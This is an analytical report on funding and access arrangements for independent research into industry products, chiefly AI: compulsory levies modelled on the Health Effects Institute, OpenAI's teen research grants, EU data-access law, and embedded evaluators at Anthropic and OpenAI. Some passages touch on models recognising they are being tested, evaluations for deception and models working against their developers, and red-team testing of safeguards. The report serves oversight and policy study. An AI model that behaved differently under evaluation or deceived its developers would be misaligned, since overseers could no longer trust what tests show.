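A developer that has to prove its model safe could do so with studies it paid for, designed and ran itself. A government could instead make the developer pay and have someone else run the research. How well this works depends on who decides how much money to provide, which questions to study, which researchers to fund and what to publish. A company that controls publication can withhold unfavourable results. If it chooses the researchers, it can fund those whose methods already tend to favour its products, a practice called industrial selection. If it picks the questions, it can fund research that draws attention away from the harms of its products. A company that controls only the amount of money can still threaten to stop paying.

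| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who picks the questions | Who chooses the researchers | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute (US, from 1980) | The government and vehicle makers | The institute, after consulting its sponsors | A committee of outside scientists | The institute, which publishes every result |
| Council for Tobacco Research (US, 1954 to 1998) | Tobacco companies | The council | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, company lawyers for some projects | The researchers, for ordinary grants |
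| Italy's charge on drug promotion (from 2005) | The law | The medicines agency | The medicines agency | Not the drug companies |
| Britain's gambling levy (from 2025) | The law | The national research funder | The national research funder | Not the gambling companies |
| OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers (2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI sets topics and researchers propose studies | OpenAI's staff and advisers | The researchers, under a grant agreement with OpenAI |

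### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected people's health. According to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), the makers and the Environmental Protection Agency distrusted each other, and the result was "dueling, defensive science". Henry Schacht, who ran the engine maker Cummins, proposed an independent body funded half by government and half by industry. His former colleague John Wall recalls his slogan, "Facts are friendly!", in *Science (and Engineering!) in Action* (2023). The Health Effects Institute opened in 1980, with the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox as its chair.

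Daniel Greenbaum, who ran the institute for almost thirty years, explained its safeguards to Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012). The EPA and industry must both agree to the board's members, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. A research committee runs open competitions and picks the winners, who must plan the statistical analysis for any major project in advance. A review committee that had no part in the study then examines the final report. At least two biostatisticians take part, and the committee can demand the underlying data. The institute publishes the report with the committee's commentary, whatever the findings. The institute takes no position on policy, because the board worries that people would otherwise suspect that later results were meant to defend an earlier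 position.

These rules prevent a company from burying a result or picking a friendly researcher. But sponsors influence the five-year plan that sets the institute's priorities, so a company can still push for the questions it prefers.

The institute's best-known work grew out of a dispute over the data behind two air pollution studies. Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable, but the researchers could not simply publish people's health records.

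The EPA, industry and Congress all called for the Health Effects Institute to settle the matter. Its board appointed a panel to oversee the work, and a new team led by Daniel Krewski got access to all the data. The team checked the records, repeated the original calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 it confirmed the original findings without exposing the participants' records, as the institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) recounts.

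This is strong evidence of independence, because vehicle makers had helped pay for a study that strengthened the case for regulating them. In 2010 the institute also reported strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse.

### Criticisms from both sides

Early critics thought the institute paid too little attention to its funders' needs. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, found that both EPA and industry officials considered the research credible and objective, and that the EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar. The agency rated at least 44% of the work as highly relevant to current policy, and the auditors thought more open dialogue between the EPA and the institute could increase the number of relevant projects. A 1993 review that Wall quotes was harsher, citing a "lack of relevance and timeliness" and poor relations with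 sponsors. This is a drawback of keeping funders at a distance, since a regulator with a decision due next year may get excellent research that doesn't address that decision.

More recent critics say the institute is too kind to industry, especially on diesel. In 2012 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. In a study finished in 2015, the institute exposed rats to exhaust from much cleaner new engines and found no cancer and only mild effects on the lungs. Critics object that a single pathologist graded the damage and that the researchers discounted changes that appeared in only one sex. These are fair questions, but the institute's findings don't contradict the agency's classification. The agency had said that the cleaner engines' effects on health were not yet clear and should be studied.

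The diesel study shows that sponsors can still influence which questions get studied. The question was a good one, and it also suited the industry, because a company that has just spent a lot of money cleaning up its engines would rather have a study of the new ones than another study of the old trucks still on the road.

A newer problem comes from the government's side. The EPA awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, about $5 million a year, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The table uses the accounts in the institute's annual report to show how the balance has changed since then.

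| Year to June | EPA grants for the air pollution programme | Industry contributions | EPA's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.3 million | $5.3 million | 45% |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.3 million | 30% |

The EPA also paid $5.1 million in 2025 for separate research on energy, mainly oil and gas, so it still provided more than half of the institute's total income. One year's accounts may partly reflect when payments arrived. But if the decline continues, the institute's main programme will depend mostly on industry funding, even though no company has tried to take it over.

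### The tobacco council

Tobacco companies also claimed to fund independent science. In 1954 the heads of the largest American companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. The committee sent doctors and journalists its selection of favourable studies. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it, and the plan was to amplify the sceptics.

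The council was a little like the Health Effects Institute in that outside scientists assessed most applications. Many of the studies they approved were sound. But company lawyers chose some "special projects" without the scientists' review. The companies also provided all the money, and nobody with an opposing interest had any say over who ran the council.

A 1998 settlement of lawsuits by American states required the tobacco companies to dissolve the council and two similar bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains that a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating them.

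Both organisations had an advisory board of respectable scientists, so having one is weak evidence that research is independent. The Health Effects Institute's more important protections are that a regulator shares the power to approve its board and that the institute must publish its findings.

### Why make the payments compulsory?

Companies may lose interest in funding research they can't influence. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a record of an American workshop, describes two attempts to pool companies' money so that researchers wouldn't depend on any one sponsor. At both institutions the companies withdrew, presumably because they would get neither credit nor influence. Another hospital created a central fund, but it told doctors which companies had funded them and made them write thank-you notes.

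A levy keeps companies from withdrawing their funding, because the law sets the amount and they can't refuse to pay. Italy has had one for about twenty years. Drug companies there originally paid 5% of their promotional spending, and part of the money went to independent trials, according to *Independent clinical research*, a page from AIFA, the country's medicines agency. The rate is now 7%, and companies report the spending themselves, excluding staff costs, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution*.

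The Italian agency uses the money for research that companies have little reason to fund, such as comparisons between existing medicines and studies of drugs for rare diseases. In its first three rounds, from 2005 to 2007, it approved 151 studies at a total cost of about €78 million, an average of roughly €520,000 each.

It is harder to tell how much doctors and patients learned from them. TranspariMED's *Italian regulator AIFA urged to take action* reports that 577 clinical trial results were missing in Italy, with three institutions accounting for about 200 of them. The figure isn't specific to levy-funded trials. But hospitals and research institutes also leave results unpublished, often through neglect, so a levy also needs a rule that researchers must publish.

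### Britain's gambling levy

Until April 2025, British gambling companies paid for research on gambling harm through voluntary contributions. The government then replaced these with a levy on licensed operators. The rates run from 0.1% to 1.1%, according to the Gambling Commission, which collects the levy. Most online operators pay the top rate on their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win back.

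The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, the minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament. Half the money is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. An online operator with a yield of £500 million would pay £5.5 million, of which £1.1 million would go to research.

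UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles most of the research share, which came to £22.1 million for 2025–26. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* lists what the money has paid for so far: 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 partnerships, four policy fellows and a research centre led by four universities. Most of this prepares for later work, and it is too early to say whether levy-funded studies reach different conclusions from the studies the industry used to pay for.

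The levy has already caused an argument about industry influence. UKRI's call for partnerships left some room for working with businesses. After UKRI clarified the rules, a critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* welcomed the change but said researchers could still work with organisations that take gambling money. A levy stops companies from choosing which researchers get grants, but companies may still form ties with the researchers who receive them.

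### Public funders can be steered too

Industry has influenced research it didn't pay for. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* uses internal documents to examine how the American sugar industry shaped a public programme on tooth decay that began in 1971. The programme concentrated on reducing the damage sugar does rather than on getting people to eat less of it. Around the same time, the National Cancer Institute let tobacco companies join the group that planned its research on a safer cigarette. The institute assumed the companies wanted safer products, knew more about cigarettes than its own staff, and would have to put the results into practice.

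Officials could give the same reasons for inviting AI developers to help plan research on AI, and those reasons would have some merit, because developers know more about their models than anyone else. Vincent Cogliano described a sensible compromise at the National Academies workshop. The World Health Organization's cancer agency lets an expert with a conflict of interest attend its meetings as an "invited specialist" and answer questions, but not interpret the cancer data or help write the conclusions. Companies still try to get around the rules. Cogliano had seen a letter offering to hide an expert's fee by increasing their travel expenses.

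Public funders also have interests. Italy's medicines agency wants research that is useful to the Italian health service, which saves money if an old drug works as well as a new one. A levy can even give the researchers it funds a small stake in the industry. If British gambling revenue fell by 10%, the research budget would lose about £2 million a year.

### Who else could pay for AI research?

The simplest alternative is for governments to pay for the research out of general taxation, which can work well. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors hoped that blood plasma from people who had recovered would help other patients. Quinn Grundy told the National Academies workshop that governments and other non-commercial funders paid for nearly all the trials of direct transfusion. Most of these trials found that plasma didn't work, and doctors quickly changed their practice. But political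 decisions by the American and Indian governments to make plasma available outside the trials made it harder to recruit patients.

Several governments now have AI institutes that test models and fund outside researchers. Ministers can change, at short notice, what these institutes study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name. A researcher who studies discrimination by AI systems could therefore lose a public funder even if no company had lobbied for the change.

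Political pressure also affects philanthropists. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, American researchers describe targeted cuts in government funding, and charities worry that the Trump administration will sue or punish them if they fund work on subjects such as disinformation and discrimination. The coalition complains that funders close to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate the remaining funding and prefer research on distant catastrophes to research on present harms.

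The coalition's members don't take money from big technology companies, and many of them study present harms, so they have a stake in this dispute. They are probably right that the balance has shifted, since philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing very fast. It is less clear whether money for research on present harms has fallen overall.

### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

Developers also fund outside researchers directly. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, and received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). That is less than $2,000 per application. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) called this "grantwashing", meaning spending a pittance on research that is bound to fail because the company withholds the information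 researchers need.

On 8 September 2026 the company announced a larger programme, worth $5 million, on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) allows up to $1 million per project, so the programme might fund as few as five. The money comes from OpenAI's business, not the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI's call for proposals covers many of the right subjects, including teenagers' emotional development, friendships and family relationships. OpenAI prefers studies that involve ChatGPT, which a company would avoid if it were trying to distract people from its own product. One of its criteria is whether people could trust a project's results, even if those results don't suit AI companies.

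A more awkward criterion is how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. This may only be meant to avoid funding the same study twice, but outsiders can't tell which proposals it rules out. The call also favours findings that people can turn into guidance for products, safeguards or regulation. *The Experiment Already Running*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), notes that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens three weeks earlier. It argues that studying which design features help teenagers is very different from asking whether a fifteen-year-old should have such a chatbot at all. Both questions are eligible, but the criteria seem to favour the first.

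OpenAI also chooses the researchers, through a panel of "internal experts and advisors". Applicants must disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest, but the panel includes OpenAI's own staff, who have the most obvious conflict. OpenAI could easily fix this by letting outside scientists choose and limiting its staff to answering questions, as the cancer agency does.

The call does not mention access to OpenAI's records. Applicants must explain how they will recruit the people they want to study. A team might therefore ask teenagers to remember how often they used ChatGPT late at night, even though OpenAI has the exact times.

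OpenAI "strongly" encourages researchers to make their findings public but doesn't require it. Every team must send the company an update in early 2027 and a final report. If the programme funds eight studies and three teams never publish, OpenAI will know all eight results and everyone else will know five. The call does not give OpenAI a veto, but researchers must also accept a grant agreement, and the call does not set out its terms.

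The terms of a funding contract can let a sponsor block publication. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told the National Academies workshop about a researcher at her university who found that a generic thyroid drug was as good as the branded version, Synthroid. The researcher had to withdraw the paper at the last minute because the contract gave the sponsor the final say over publication. The paper eventually appeared. The University of California now bans contracts that let a funder control publication, but many other universities don't.

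SmarterArticles also objects that researchers who heard in mid-November would have only about four months before the update was due. This objection seems less serious, because the update is about progress and applicants propose their own completion dates. A long study is possible if $1 million would cover it.

The programme is better than a private contract and could well produce useful research. But OpenAI decides how much to spend, sets the topics and picks the researchers, so reassuring results would not be very convincing, even if every study were honest.

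### What would an AI levy raise?

An abstract for the same National Academies workshop proposed that companies should pay for research into the possible harms of their products without controlling any part of it. If AI developers were charged 1.1% of their revenue, a rate taken from the British gambling levy, they would pay $110 million for every $10 billion they earned. If a fifth of that went to research, as in Britain, researchers would get $22 million.

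At that rate, a developer with revenue of $2.3 billion would contribute as much to research as OpenAI's entire programme on teenagers. If the whole levy went to research, developers with a combined revenue of $50 billion would provide $550 million a year, about as much as philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

Deciding what to base the levy on would be harder. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, so the law would have to define which revenue comes from AI, and companies would have an incentive to classify as little as possible as AI revenue. A levy on revenue would also miss a developer that gives its models away. Legislators could instead charge for the computing power used in training, which European and Californian law already uses to decide which models or developers face stricter rules. But companies would then owe the levy before they had earned anything from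 the model.

The fund would also need a board to run it. The Health Effects Institute works partly because the EPA had its own reasons to want evidence of harm, so neither the agency nor the industry could fill the board with allies. Many governments want their AI companies to grow quickly, which makes them a weaker check on developers. It might be better for governments to share the power to approve the board with groups that represent patients, parents or workers, which would also have agendas, but different ones from the developers'.

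## Does compulsory access to data and models produce independent evidence?

A levy could pay for a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, but the researchers would still need to know how often the teenagers used a chatbot and what it told them. The developer holds those records, along with its incident reports and internal test results. Some problems can't be discovered by questioning the public version of a chatbot. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' conversations. The gap lasted about eleven months and covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

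In October 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research reported that 72% of the independent AI researchers it surveyed saw a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. The coalition surveyed its own members, and its announcement gives no sample size. It also campaigns for laws that would guarantee access. Its members take no money from big technology companies, so the survey probably missed many researchers who get data through partnerships with those companies. The 72% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole field, but it does show that a lack of transparency is a common complaint among researchers without such partnerships.

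### What happened when access was voluntary

Social media companies tried sharing data voluntarily before AI developers did. In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of users' data, Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, a body set up by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, academics would choose the projects, and Facebook could not veto publication. In principle, this solved most of the problems with industry funding.

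But the data came very late. By 2019 the foundations were threatening to pull out, and Facebook did not release the main dataset until February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, with random noise added to protect users. King and Persily attributed much of the delay to the difficulty of protecting privacy.

The data were also wrong. In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had left about half of its American users out of the data, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published separately. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

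An error like this can badly distort a study. Suppose half of users are politically engaged, and 10% of them share a false story, compared with 2% of the rest. The true figure is 6%, but a researcher using Facebook's data would have found 10%. In this example the mistake makes the platform look worse, which is one reason to think it was an accident. Researchers still had no way to check the data against the original records, and Giglietto caught the problem only because a second source happened to exist.

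The experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election went better. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers, though Meta's staff handled the raw data. But the 63 temporary measures Meta had in force at the time led to a dispute over one experiment. It gave some users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by Facebook's algorithm, and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had changed the algorithm during the study to show people less misinformation.

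This objection is stronger than the general complaint about the 63 measures, because a change to the ranking algorithm mostly affects the group that still has a ranked feed. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one. The academics had warned in their paper that the results might differ at another time. That warning reasonably limits how far the finding applies, but it doesn't tell readers what the ordinary algorithm does, and only Meta could run the experiment again.

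### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 replaces some of this goodwill with a legal duty. The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two ways researchers can get these companies' data under Article 40. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts, or apply to a regulator for non-public data. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, non-public data may include people's recommendation histories and a company's internal documents.

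An application for non-public data has five steps.

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The European Commission (2025) explains that applicants must belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the project, according to the Croatian regulator's page, HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. The project has to examine "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to public health or minors, or what the company is doing about them.
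2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most large American technology companies, this is Ireland. A researcher can apply through their own country's regulator, but it only passes on the application with an initial assessment, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*.
3. The regulator sends the request to the company, which can accept it or, within 15 days, ask for a change. The Act allows only two reasons for this: the company doesn't have the data, or sharing it would cause significant harm to security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must also suggest another way to meet the request.
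4. The regulator decides whether to accept the change, and the company has to comply.
5. The researcher analyses the data and publishes the results, without needing the company's approval.

The third step puts a burden of proof on the company, which has to justify withholding data. In the 2020 election studies, by contrast, the academics needed Meta's permission to do anything.

Article 40 still has two limits for research on harm. A company that has never measured something can truthfully answer that it doesn't have the data, so Article 40 gives it no reason to start measuring. Article 40 also gives researchers access to records but doesn't let them require experiments. They could find out that unhappy teenagers spend more time with a chatbot, but they could not make the company change the chatbot for half of them, which would be the best way to learn whether the chatbot caused the unhappiness.

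### Requests, findings and fines

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). By 20 May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators met the companies to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By September the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. So at least one application appears to have succeeded, but that is too few to judge what evidence the law will produce.

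The route to public data has existed since 2023 and has a longer record, much of it bad. The Weizenbaum Institute found that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. X had set restrictive eligibility rules and tight quotas, reviewed applications slowly and blocked researchers from collecting data automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Under the decision, a platform can't use high prices to restrict research, reject applicants because of their affiliation or location, or ban automated collection in its terms. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

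Companies must share only the data necessary for studying "systemic risks", and the law firm Hogan Lovells reports their complaint that the Act defines the term poorly. The complaint is fair, and the poor definition makes borderline requests hard to handle. But X used a narrow reading of the term against researchers, and the Commission rejected that reading. Letting a regulator decide which requests qualify, as already happens for non-public data, seems better than letting the company decide.

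### Does it cover chatbots?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings at least part of it under Article 40. The duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Most conversations with ChatGPT may not involve a web search, and the Commission has not decided whether the designation covers the chat function.

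OpenAI has to assess risks from its search engine and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function might count as one. They add that the way a company trains and designs a model also affects its search answers, so researchers could learn a good deal about ChatGPT even if the chat function doesn't count.

The uncertainty matters most for the harms that are hardest to study from outside. A study of which news sites ChatGPT cites is clearly about search, but a study of whether long conversations at night make lonely teenagers lonelier may not be, so OpenAI could dispute the request for data. Other developers' chatbots would need their own designations unless they are part of a designated service. Article 40 also applies to services already in use in the EU, so it doesn't help researchers who want to test a model before its release.

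### Government experts and outside testers

The AI Act gives the Commission, but not researchers in general, access to the models themselves. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can require the developer to give them access, including to source code. An official panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a risk. These powers should improve the Commission's decisions, but they are a weaker source of evidence for everyone else, because the public will learn only what the Commission publishes.

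Outsiders can test a public chatbot without requesting data, but trying to get past its safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close their accounts or sue. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech, but a judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research complains that large AI companies have served aggressive subpoenas on small non-profits. Even a failed lawsuit may bankrupt a small group or deter others from similar research.

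*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. The EU's voluntary code of practice contains a similar promise, but it covers only the companies that signed. A law could protect testers of every model. It would need to distinguish researchers from criminals posing as researchers, for example by requiring testers to report dangerous flaws to the developer first. Protecting testers is probably the least burdensome reform discussed here, since developers don't have to hand over anything.

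### Evaluators inside the company

Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face breach, which happened long before there was a final version to test. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't observe through a chat window. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is one of several organisations that now place staff inside developers' offices.

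In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The following month, it announced that it had started with METR (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

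Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access was much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of these arrangements with a researcher's rights under Article 40.

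| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publishing | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions | No law requires Anthropic to continue |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | After six weeks, with a larger project intended for 2027 |
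| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | After four months |
| Researcher under Article 40 | Non-public data that the regulator approves | The company has no veto | The regulator can withdraw access if the researcher no longer qualifies |

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo says its agreement does not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.

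These terms are better than the ones evaluators had a few months earlier. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Ethyl obtained the same power over the Bureau of Mines' reports in 1924. Unlike the Bureau, METR disclosed the condition at the top of its report.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and security researchers often accept one of about 90 days, but without a deadline OpenAI could block publication indefinitely.

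### What embedded evaluators have found

Voluntary access has already produced findings that the developers presumably did not want. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's next report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

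But evaluators can examine only what they are given access to. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI had treated the project as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo finds no sign in that part that a model works against its developers, it will have learned little about the rest. A company that wanted reassuring results could get them without falsifying anything, by choosing what evaluators examine.

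Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a critical report. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which would concern a regulator of accountants as much as funding ties would. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are good evidence that it is willing to criticise the company anyway. But they can't show what would happen if a criticism threatened a release worth billions of dollars, which is when a legal right of access would matter most.

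### Privacy, security and trade secrets

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post in public, so researchers should not have a right to read everyone's conversations. Most studies don't need that access. A researcher studying late-night use needs to know when people used the chatbot, but seldom their exact words. Users can also volunteer their own chat histories, though the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

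Adding noise, as Facebook did, protects privacy but hides rare harms, including some of the worst. Suppose a developer adds random errors with a standard deviation of 20 to each count. The errors make no practical difference to a count of 50,000 people who used a chatbot after midnight. But if 12 people harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them, the published figure could easily be 40, or below zero. For rare harms, it is better to let a small team examine the exact records under strict rules, as Krewski's team did with the air pollution data.

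Thieves may also target any outsider with access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used up a large amount of its credit for running public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. These incidents are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the embedded arrangements do, but a weak reason to refuse access altogether.

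Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the evidence that matters most may also be the most useful to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

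The redactions matter more because much of the evidence, METR writes, had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one sounds more certain.

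*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for the public to rely on experts' private judgement. That seems right when experts who have seen the same evidence could reasonably disagree. Publishing everything would still be a mistake if it helped competitors build dangerous systems sooner.

Showing the full evidence to someone else who can challenge the evaluator's interpretation would partly solve this problem. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the same organisation. A law could require developers to let evaluators send unredacted findings to a regulator, and forbid developers from ending an evaluator's access without the regulator's consent.
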